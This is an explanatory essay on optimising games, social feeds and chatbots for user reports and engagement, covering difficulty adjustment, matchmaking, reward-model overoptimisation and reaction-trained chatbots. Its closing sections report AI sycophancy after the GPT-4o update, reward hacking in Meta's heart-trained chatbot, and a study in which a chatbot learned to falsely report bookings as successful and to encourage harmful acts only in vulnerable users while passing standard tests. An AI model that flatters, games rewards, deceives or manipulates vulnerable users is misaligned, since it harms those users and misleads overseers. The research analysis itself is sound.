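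Both the real adaptation and the information increased immersion. Compared with no information, the full explanation had a significant effect, but the vaguer description did not. Players averaged 336 points with no information, 384 with the full explanation and 408 with the vague description, though only the vague description's average was significantly higher than 336. This suggests that the information affected how people played as well as how they answered the questionnaire. Some players said they had tried to use the timer to their advantage.

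In the second experiment, 60 people played a Halloween game for 20 minutes. For half of them, the game adjusted its difficulty between levels. Telling people about the adjustment had almost as large an effect on immersion as the adjustment itself (partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation a factor explains, was 0.15 versus 0.16). Both effects were still there at the end. Neither experiment found that telling people about the adjustment changed the effect of the adjustment itself, although studies of this size could easily miss such an interaction.

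These experiments support difficulty adjustment more than the studies that found no increase in enjoyment, since real adaptation did make players feel more immersed. But they also show how easily surveys can overstate an adaptive system's benefits. If a studio announces an adaptive mode and compares its users with people playing the ordinary game, it will measure the effects of the adaptation and the announcement together. To separate them, it should tell everyone the same thing and randomly choose who gets the adaptation.

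Asking for comparisons instead of ratings wouldn't remove this bias, because someone who expects the adaptive version to be better may prefer it whichever order they play in. Surveying more people would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Raters of language models could have the same bias if they knew which response came from the newer model.

The players' reports may still have been accurate, since people who think a game is responding to them might become more absorbed in it. In that case the reports are good evidence of how the players felt but poor evidence of why. A designer usually needs to know why, because if a feature works only while people believe in it, telling them that the game adapts could have the same effect without the feature.

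### Searching for a model's mistakes

Even if players report exactly what they enjoyed, a model fitted to a limited number of reports will make mistakes. These mistakes matter more when designers search for the level the model scores highest, because the search can't distinguish a fun level from one the model overrates.

For example, suppose levels vary in how fun they are with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to fun. For a level chosen at random, the average error is zero. But the highest-scoring of ten levels will score about 2.2 above average, and half of this, 1.1, will be error. The highest-scoring of 12,000 levels, the number of settings in the Mario search, will score about 5.5 above average, of which 2.8 will be error, so the overestimate grows with the number of levels the program searches.

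In this example the search is still worthwhile, because the chosen level is 2.8 units more fun than average. The problem is worse if the model makes bigger errors on unusual levels. Suppose the program can choose from 1,000 familiar levels that the model scores perfectly and 1,000 strange ones for which its errors have a standard deviation of 3. Both groups have the same average fun and vary equally around it. The best familiar level will score about 3.2, all of it real. The highest-scoring strange level will score about 10.2, of which only 1.0 is real. The program will choose the strange level, and the player will get less than a third of the available improvement. If strange levels are also less fun on average, the player could be better off with a random level.

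The Mario generator ran this kind of risk. Pedersen and colleagues' players had tried only 16 kinds of level. If Shaker and colleagues' larger group played the same 16, nearly all of the 12,000 candidates were kinds that nobody in the data had played.

In RLHF, this problem is called reward-model overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured it systematically in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying people to judge every stage of training, they used a large reward model instead and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

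One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, much as the Mario program did with levels. For this method, they found that the improvement according to the large model roughly followed a simple formula:

improvement = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimised responses have moved from the original model's, as the square root of the KL divergence between them. α reflects how well the smaller reward model guides the search at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors take over. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the improvement peaks at d = 2 and is gone by d = 4. A developer watching only the smaller model's score would see no reason to stop at d = 2.

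Optimising for preferences still causes problems. Whitfill and Slocum cite studies from 2023 to 2025 which found that common preference measures often reward longer responses, a polished style and flattery, sometimes even when factual errors go uncorrected. Some of this may come from reward models that wrongly predict what people like, and some from people liking these things. If a reward model scores length more highly than people do, new human judgements will reveal the mistake, because approval will fall as the score rises. If people themselves approve of persuasive wrong answers, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, approval will rise too, and only an independent check of the facts will help. Similarly, asking the players in the placebo experiments again would produce the same praise for an adaptation that didn't exist.

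### Racetracks designed to excite

*Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (Barthet, Branco and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer system that designs rally-game tracks to make players' arousal, or level of excitement, rise, fall or fluctuate. It searches for suitable tracks using a model of arousal based on data from more than 100 people, who played the game and then recorded how their arousal had changed from moment to moment. The system evaluates each new track by having a computer-controlled car drive round it. Every three seconds, the model finds the most similar moments in the human data and uses them to predict whether arousal would go up or down.

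The researchers compared random track-building with evolutionary search and with a search that used reinforcement learning to build the track piece by piece. The table gives the share of each race in which the predicted change in arousal matched the target, using data from all players.

| Target | Random | Evolutionary search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising arousal | 72% | 84% | 88% |
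| Falling arousal | 66% | 82% | 82% |
| Fluctuating arousal | 57% | 68% | 75% |

Barthet and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can accurately generate tracks to match a target. But the same model guided the search and scored the finished tracks, and nobody played them. A better search method should score higher whether it finds more exciting tracks or just more of the model's mistakes, so these results can't show which happened.

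The model's predictions are likely to include mistakes. All the human data came from a single track layout, so the model had to extrapolate how people would respond to any other. The computer-controlled car also accelerated constantly and ran into opponents that most people would have avoided.

The results for different groups of players also look suspicious. Barthet and colleagues identified one group of skilled players whose arousal rose steadily during the original race, but even the best random tracks for this group produced rising predicted arousal only 51% of the time. In another skilled group, arousal rose sharply and then gradually declined, but the best random tracks for them produced rising predicted arousal 90% of the time. It would be odd if new tracks really reversed the two groups' reactions. Barthet and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is the car, which drove about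 as well as a beginner and so couldn't reproduce how either group would have played.

They acknowledge that only a study with human players can show whether the tracks have the intended effect. They also suggest using people's feedback on the generated tracks to improve the model. This would provide data on the tracks the search chooses, where the model's mistakes matter most. Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout training for much the same reason.

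## Does longer play mean that players like a game more?

Players' reports are easy to bias, and most people never fill in a questionnaire, so studios tend to measure engagement, which a game's servers can record for everyone. In *EOMM*, a paper on choosing opponents in online games, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) describe an earlier system that asked players after each match how much they had enjoyed it, but object that nobody had shown it could collect enough answers. Most of them worked at the publisher Electronic Arts, and they had records of 36.9 million matches.

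Engagement also brings in money. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) studied a free mobile puzzle game that earns money from advertisements and small purchases. About 48% of new players came back the day after installing it, and 9% played on day 28. More than 99% of those who left for good in the first four weeks had never spent any money. A studio with such a game has a strong reason to keep people playing whether or not they enjoy it. Companies that train feeds and chatbots on users' reactions have a similar reason to keep people using them.

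### Setting difficulty to maximise play

In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) adjusted difficulty explicitly to maximize how long people play. They point out that systems that react to signs of boredom or frustration have no numerical goal, so designers can't work out how strong the reaction should be. Their system represents a player's progress as a graph in which each link between two stages has a probability. Changing the difficulty changes these probabilities, and the program looks for the values that keep the player in the graph longest.

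A simple example shows what such a target rewards. Suppose a player who loses a round gives up 20% of the time and otherwise tries again, while a player who wins always moves on to the next level. If w is the chance of winning a round and V is the number of rounds the player can expect to play after this level, then:

expected rounds from now on = (1 + wV) / (1 − 0.8(1 − w))

The designer can set w to 70% (easy) or 30% (hard). Early in the game, with V = 10, the easy setting gives 10.5 rounds and the hard one 9.1, because winning leads to more levels. On the last level, V is 0 because a player who wins has nothing left to do, and the easy setting gives 1.3 rounds and the hard one 2.3. A system that maximised play would therefore make the last level hard, even though the player might well prefer to finish the game.

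Xue and colleagues used their system in several Electronic Arts games and observed increases in engagement of up to 9%, with no clear effect on revenue.

### A trial with 330,000 players

The company behind the puzzle game ran a larger trial, which Ascarza and colleagues analysed. Players match coloured pieces to complete a level within a set number of moves or amount of time. After level 40, and every 20 levels after that, they reach a gate and must either wait five days or pay about a dollar to continue. They can also buy extras that make a level easier.

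The trial covered about 330,000 people who had passed level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week, which the company took as a sign that they might leave. The company randomly assigned about 42% of them to easier boards, on which neighbouring pieces were more likely to share a colour and special pieces were more common. The less someone had played that week, the more help they got. The rest kept the usual boards. The adjustment was not visible to players, so their expectations of a better game are unlikely to explain the results.

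The first day gives the cleanest comparison, because on later days the amount of help depended on how much people had played since the trial began.

| | Usual boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed per person | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
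| Rounds with a purchase, per 100 people | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Over the following 30 days, people in the easier group were active on about one more day and completed about ten more rounds than the holdout group, which Ascarza and colleagues describe as roughly a 20% increase in engagement. They also spent more money, which surprised the company because it had expected people to spend more when the game was harder.

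### How the records pointed the wrong way

The company's expectation was reasonable given its records. Across the first 100 levels, a level's difficulty had a correlation of 0.55 with the chance that a player spent money during a round. An analyst who saw only this figure might have recommended making the game harder.

But in the same records, a level's difficulty had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of players who reached it and then left. Spending per round doesn't account for the later purchases lost when players leave. Harder levels also tend to come later, so the people who reach them are the ones who have stayed, and they may be more willing to pay on any level.

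The trial avoided these problems by giving similar players different boards on the same levels. On the first day, the chance that a player spent real money in a given round was practically the same in both groups. But the group with easier boards played 22% more rounds and made purchases in 21% more rounds, so the extra spending came almost entirely from extra play.

Players with easier boards also bought different things. They used extras in about 2.0% of rounds instead of 2.3%, as one would expect, since they needed less help. But they were more likely to pay to get through a gate. Ascarza and colleagues think that people who have just made good progress are more eager to continue. In the earlier records, players who paid at a gate had passed more levels that day than those who didn't, which fits this explanation.

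Ascarza and colleagues estimate that the easier boards earned the company an extra seven or eight cents per person over 30 days, about four-fifths of it from purchases. They calculate the advertising part roughly, assuming that a thousand advertisements bring in $7 and that players see one every five rounds, so ten extra rounds are worth about 1.4 cents.

### What the trial says about liking

The trial provides good evidence that easier boards made these people play more, but whether they liked the game more is less clear. When players had lives left after a round, easier boards raised the chance that they started another within ten minutes from 81.8% to 83.9%. Under the logistic choice rule with β = 1, the value of playing on relative to stopping rose by 0.15 units. Some of this increase probably came from enjoyment, since the shooter players in Klimmt and colleagues' experiment rated the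 easy setting highest. But some could have come from a wish to reach the next gate, which would look the same in the telemetry.

Ascarza and colleagues say the system changes the game for people who enjoy it less, and they infer lower enjoyment from less play. Someone who played only four rounds because they had exams that week would get the same easy boards as someone who was bored.

The choice of measure also affects which players a studio would help if it could help only some of them. Easier boards increased play more than average among people who had failed their current level many times, but mostly did not increase their spending more than average. Among people who had bought something before level 20, easier boards increased play no more than they did among others, but increased revenue by more than twice the average amount. A studio would therefore help the stuck players if it measured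 play and the early buyers if it measured revenue, but neither measure shows who would enjoy the help most.

The results may not apply to keener players, because the trial included only people who had played little recently. Ascarza and colleagues expect that making the game too easy could put off players who want a challenge.

### When the opponent is the difficulty

A puzzle game can let everyone win more often, but in a match between two people, one person's win is the other's loss, so the software can only influence who wins and when. The choice of opponent sets the difficulty for both players. Skill-based matchmaking, which pairs players of similar ability, is the multiplayer version of aiming for a 50% win rate.

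Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues asked whether this keeps people playing. They looked at how often players of a popular Electronic Arts game stopped for at least a week after a match, depending on their last three results:

| Last three results, most recent last | Stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | about 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

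Players were almost as likely to stop after a loss that followed two wins as after a third loss in a row, so the latest result seems to matter more than the streak. They were also more likely to stop after a third win in a row than after a win that followed two losses.

The researchers' method, engagement-optimised matchmaking, uses such differences to choose opponents. Suppose Ann has lost her last two matches and Ben has won his last two. If Ann beats Ben, her risk of stopping is 2.7% and his is 4.9%, a total of 7.6. If Ben wins, her risk is 5.1% and his is 3.7%, a total of 8.8. Leaving out draws, an even match has an expected total of 8.2. If Ann were good enough to win 80% of the time, the expected total would be 7.8, so the method would favour the less even match. It calculates this total for every possible pair of waiting players, then chooses the set of pairs with the lowest overall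 risk.

Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues also worked out when skill-based matchmaking would keep the most players. If only the next result affects whether people stop playing, pairing equally skilled players is best when it produces more draws and a drawn match drives away fewer people than a match that someone wins. But in their data, about 20% of matches were draws however unequal the players were. If that holds and only the next result matters, every way of pairing people loses the same number of players. Their method can therefore do better only because players differ in how they react to a result, for example because some have just lost several matches in a row.

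They tested the method in a simulation with between 100 and 500 waiting players. It kept slightly fewer players than skill-based matchmaking in the smallest group, and about 0.7% more on average in the larger ones. As with the racetrack generator in the previous section, they used the same model to choose matches and to score the results, so the simulation can't show whether real players would react as the model predicts.

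The researchers suggest that a gain of 0.7% per match would grow to 15% over 20 matches. But only about half of the simulated players continued after each match. At that rate, about two in a million would play 20 more matches, so a 15% gain among them would mean little. Keen players continue more often, but the simulation didn't track individual players from one match to the next.

The simulation also counted people as having stopped if they didn't play again within eight hours, so someone who enjoyed the game in the evening and then went to bed counted as a failure.

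### Using one player to keep another

*Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) considers engagement beyond the next match. In its simplest model, players have either high or low skill and quit only after a losing streak. To maximise engagement, the system should make as many matches as possible between high-skilled players who are one loss from quitting and low-skilled players who are not at risk of quitting.

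Suppose players quit after two losses in a row, and high-skilled players always beat low-skilled ones. Two high-skilled players have just lost and two low-skilled players have just won. Skill-based matchmaking pairs the high-skilled players with each other, so one of them loses again and quits. If each faces a low-skilled player instead, nobody quits, because the low-skilled players take both losses. Those two players will now quit if they lose their next game.

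In the same model, selling advantages to players can increase engagement when most players are low-skilled, because it changes the mix of strong and weak players. Even low-skilled players who don't pay may be better off in some cases.

The later journal version of *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* applies an extended model to data from an online chess platform and estimates that the best policy would increase engagement by 4–6% compared with skill-based matchmaking. *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that the data covered 5.4 million matches on Lichess. Because the researchers analysed existing matches, the estimate depends on the model's account of why people quit. Lei says in the release that such policies can extend play "without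 sacrificing overall balance". That is hard to reconcile with the simple case, where the best policy is to create mismatches deliberately.

### What players suspect

Some players suspect that companies running live games already arrange wins and losses to keep them playing. These two papers describe how a company could do this, but they are not evidence that any company does. Activision, which publishes the shooter series Call of Duty, lists connection quality, waiting time and skill among the factors its system uses in its *Matchmaking Series* (2024), but does not list a prediction of who is about to quit. Outsiders can't easily check the company's account.

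Losing streaks are weak evidence of manipulation, because chance produces many of them. Activision notes that about 3% of players would lose five perfectly even matches in a row. Over 20 such matches, a player has about a 25% chance of losing five in a row at least once.

Players have run more informative tests of whether skill affects matchmaking. GamesRadar+'s *Chatter over Call of Duty Black Ops 7's skill-based matchmaking* describes how a YouTuber compared matches on an established account with matches on a new one. The results suggested that the game weighted skill more heavily than fans had hoped. But the developer had said only that it would consider skill minimally, so some difference between the accounts would be consistent with that. Such a difference also wouldn't show whether the matchmaking was designed to prevent people from quitting.

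### Activision's test

In early 2024, Activision also tested skill matching on real players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. It loosened the limits on skill differences for half of the North American players and kept the usual system for the other half. After a month, it divided players into ten equal groups by skill and compared the two versions.

| Measure | Effect of looser skill matching |
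|---|---|
| Returning within 14 days | Down for 90% of players, up for the top 10% |
| Quitting during a match | Up for 80% of players, down for the top 10% |
| Very one-sided team matches | Up at every skill level |
| Kills per minute | Down for the bottom 20–30%, up for the top 10%, little change in between |

The results make sense if opponents determine how difficult a match is. Looser matching gave the best players weaker opponents and the weakest players harder matches. Activision also compared two Call of Duty games. Players in the bottom tenth finished in the lower half of a match close to 90% of the time in the game with little skill matching, and about 75% of the time in the game with tighter matching.

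Activision also tried tighter matching in Modern Warfare III. Quitting fell among 90% of players, but high-skilled players had a worse experience, and the company didn't adopt the change. So even with engagement as the measure, Activision had to decide how much the top players should count. If every player had counted equally, the quit rates would have favoured tighter matching.

The main test has some problems. Friends can play together as a party, which Activision says can mix the groups in its experiments. Activision also sorted players by their average skill rating during the test, and the looser matching might have changed those ratings. Its warning that removing skill matching entirely would drive players away within months goes well beyond the evidence from a one-month test in which skill still counted.

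Activision acknowledges that there is "no direct measure for 'fun'" and relies on quit rates, return rates, match results and surveys. It reports that people who quit more, and people in one-sided matches, tend to say they had less fun. The most important gap is that it doesn't report whether the two halves of the test gave different answers about fun. Because players were assigned at random, that comparison would have been a good test of whether looser matching changed enjoyment as well as play.

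### What players say and what later games did

Many Call of Duty players say they dislike skill matching. The people who complain may not be typical: the top tenth returned more often with looser matching, and keen, skilled players may also be more likely to post about the game. Close matches may also be tiring, so players could enjoy each one less even if they return more often. Players also can't see what their matches would have been like under the other system. The test doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

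In 2025 the developer Treyarch gave the critics much of what they wanted. *Black Ops 7 “Minimal” SBMM Will Be Default* (Co, 2025) reported in October that Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 would give skill minimal weight in matchmaking by default, after Treyarch had tried this in a public test version. PC Gamer's *After warring with fans for years Black Ops 7 will finally ditch* called it a reversal of a policy that went back to Call of Duty 4. Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025) said that most playlists (menus of game modes) used this "Open" matchmaking at launch, while one "Standard" playlist gave skill more weight.

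Activision had earlier been reluctant to offer a playlist without skill matching. It said on Call of Duty's website in 2024 that weaker players would probably avoid such a playlist, leaving only strong players to face each other. Black Ops 7 wasn't a clean test of this prediction, because Open matchmaking was the default and still gave skill some weight.

Treyarch soon made the Standard playlist easier to find. Pure Xbox's *Skill-Based Matchmaking Is Becoming More Prominent Again In Black Ops 7 Multiplayer* (2025) reported in December that the developer had seen "increased engagement" with the playlist. This suggests that some people liked the option, but players who choose a playlist are not a random sample, so the increase doesn't show that most players would prefer it.

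In July 2026, Treyarch introduced another matchmaking system in several playlists. Mahmoud's *Call of Duty offers ‘clarity’ on new matchmaking system* quotes the official explanation, which promised better team balancing and a wide variety of matches but didn't say how much skill would count. In August, GamesRadar+'s *Modern Warfare 4 beta hasn't even started yet* reported that, according to Call of Duty's official account, quit rates had fallen at every skill level since the change, by 41% for more than half of players. The account also said that open matchmaking had brought more quitting and many ratings of "Not Fun". Players disputed some of the company's other figures, such as those showing shorter waiting times.

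These figures include a direct measure of enjoyment, which the 2024 report lacked, but they are harder to interpret. A comparison of quit rates before and after a new season also reflects the season's other new content and any change in who was playing. Activision could have avoided this problem by keeping a random group of players on the old system.

When Modern Warfare 4 launched in October 2026, its matchmaking clearly took skill into account. Highton (2026), in *Does Modern Warfare 4 Have SBMM or Open Matchmaking?*, first reported that the game had no open matchmaking, which the developers hadn't advertised, but corrected this after players found signs of it in the Popular Modes playlists. The complaints continued, and GAMINGbible's *Call of Duty devs slap back at players* (2026) reported the developer Joe Cecot's reply that there is no "perfecting" skill-based matchmaking. The series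 has therefore not settled on either approach, and its changes don't show which one players enjoy more.

### Play time and well-being

Researchers outside the studios have asked more broadly whether people who play longer feel better in general. In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact average levels of well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) combined publishers' records of nearly 39,000 people playing seven games with three surveys over six weeks. They found little or no effect of play time on well-being. People's reasons for playing mattered more. Those who played because they wanted to tended to report higher well-being than those who felt they had to.

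Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being in casual adult Nintendo players*. Among 703 American adults, how well people thought gaming fitted into their lives predicted their well-being, but time spent on Nintendo games over the previous two weeks did not. The first result isn't evidence of cause and effect, because people who are happy with their lives may also view their hobbies more favourably.

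Players in both studies may still have enjoyed themselves, because someone can love a game without becoming more satisfied with life. *Affective uplift during video game play*, another study by Vuorre and colleagues, came closer to measuring enjoyment by recording the moods people reported while playing PowerWash Simulator, a game about cleaning. Mood was slightly better during play than at the start of a session, and most of the improvement came in the first 15 minutes. If other games are similar, a change that extends a session from one hour to two could have hardly any effect on mood.

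A studio could collect this kind of evidence in its own trials. If the puzzle-game company had surveyed a random 1% of its 330,000 players and all had answered, the 3,300 or so responses would have been enough to detect a difference in enjoyment of about a tenth of a standard deviation between the two groups. The survey would also have to reach people who had stopped playing, since those who disliked the game most may have been the first to leave.

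## What happened when feeds and chatbots were trained on users' reactions?

Social media and chatbot companies also record what people do far more often than they ask whether people are glad they did it. Social media companies use these records to choose the posts in each person's feed, and some AI developers have used them to train chatbots.

### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a company that wanted only to benefit its users could still make them worse off by giving them more of what they use. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

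In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at a series of items such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v to the reflective self and costs W in time the user could have spent elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing, but the user keeps going for as long as the next item tempts the impulsive self, which happens with probability p each time. This gives:

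items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table compares four feeds, with W = 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Slower to get to the point | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Two of the changes lengthen the session from five items to eight, but one cuts the benefit to 2 and the other raises it to 8. A company that records only session length can't tell these two changes apart. The last feed doubles the original session length without tempting the impulsive self, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

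If the company keeps making the original feed harder to put down, sessions get longer until p reaches 5/6, where users look at ten items and get no benefit. Beyond that point the reflective self decides not to open the app, and use falls to zero. A company that tuned p for the longest sessions would therefore choose 5/6.

The model assumes that people correctly predict how much they will benefit from a visit, but someone who underestimates the pull of the feed might keep coming back and regretting it. Like Evans and colleagues in their work on temptation, Kleinberg and colleagues treat what people want on reflection as what they really want. They suggest that companies ask users how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths, and rely less on session length if satisfaction falls as sessions get longer.

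### What Twitter users said they wanted

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

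The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the newest-first timeline, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| Author expressed hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |
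| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so their past reactions contained some information about what they wanted. But they liked the political tweets in the ranked timeline less than those in the newest-first one. Twitter's experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The mismatch may arise because people reply to tweets that annoy them, and a ranking based on predicted replies then shows them more tweets like those.

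Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This timeline contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking. But it mostly removed tweets from the other political side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's stated wishes were therefore better evidence of what they wanted to read, but following them could mean they hear less from people they disagree with. The result is exploratory, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of the tweets available. A platform that could search millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

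### Training for longer conversations

Chai is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on records of its conversations. They then used best-of-n sampling to send the highest-scoring of four possible replies, without retraining the chatbot.

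The researchers tested three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would keep chatting, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one, and the third whether both would happen. Separate groups of new users each used one version for 30 days, and another group used the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
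|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. Pressing the button is a fairly clear complaint, but people can end a conversation for unrelated reasons, such as having to go to work. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the last two targets could be due to chance.

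In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so returning after a month would be better evidence of benefit than a long conversation. But their model leaves out addiction, in which past use changes how much a person later enjoys using something or going without it. A lonely person might return to a companion chatbot every day because it helps, or because it has replaced other company. Irvine and colleagues argue that people talk for longer when they find the replies captivating. Their 30-day comparison covers conversation length, requests for new replies and retention, but not the star ratings the app also collects, so it doesn't show whether people liked the chatbot more.

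Conversation length also depends on things other than the replies. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively.

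OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals together, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.88 to 0.82. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.84 to 0.76, even though users rate both replies the same as before.

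OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of users, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The thumbs signal was probably not the only cause, because signs of trouble appeared before the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that company leaders began receiving puzzling emails in March from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

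People involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal, for *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, that OpenAI had also trained it on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users were evidently choosing responses for other qualities, which could include a clearer style as well as flattery.

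OpenAI tested the April update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that this version won the user test because people came back more often, and that the team responsible for the chatbot's behaviour had warned that it was too sycophantic.

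The user test usefully showed how real people responded. But a company would expect approval and return visits to rise whether the chatbot had become more helpful or more flattering.

### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) published a more detailed account of training on reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict which messages from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart, or "Love", reaction from users, then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

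| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. It also began saying goodbye too early. When one user typed gibberish several times, the version with the highest weight kept wishing them well and saying "bye". This is reward hacking, or scoring well on the reward without doing what the developers intended.

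The goodbyes came from the training data. People often add a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, which led the chatbot to learn to say goodbye. The puzzle-game company had similarly misread a correlation when it expected harder levels to bring in more money, but it found the mistake because its trial measured spending directly. Meta's trial measured hearts, which the chatbot had been trained to get, so success on that measure couldn't show whether people were better off.

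Hearts are also rare, with about 0.1% of messages receiving one, so a 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. A 10-percentage-point rise in a person's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, but the trial raised the rate by only 0.028 points. If the ratio means hearts per message and hearts cause people to stay, that increase would raise the odds by about 0.02%.

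The researchers say that the training raised hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. At least for helpfulness, that is a fair description of the version with the lower weight, which they preferred. With the higher weight, the helpfulness score fell by 16%, which is a substantial loss.

Chai and Meta each trained their chatbots on a signal they took as evidence that people were satisfied, but Chai's reward model favoured replies that kept a conversation going, while Meta's favoured replies that ended it.

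### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot can also learn to treat some users differently from others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this by having other language models play the users and give the chatbot's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

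The experiments used four settings. In one, the chatbot tried to book something for the user, but its booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure and couldn't see it for themselves, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users treated the chatbot as a therapist and told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When these users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

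Most real people would probably not reward such advice, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting reward it. They gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice.

To see why, suppose that 98% of users approve only of sound advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. A chatbot that can recognise the 2% from what they write can encourage only them and get 100%. A developer watching the average approval rate would see only a small improvement, and might welcome it.

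Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. The chatbot trained when 2% of its users were vulnerable scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxic language as before training. Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them.

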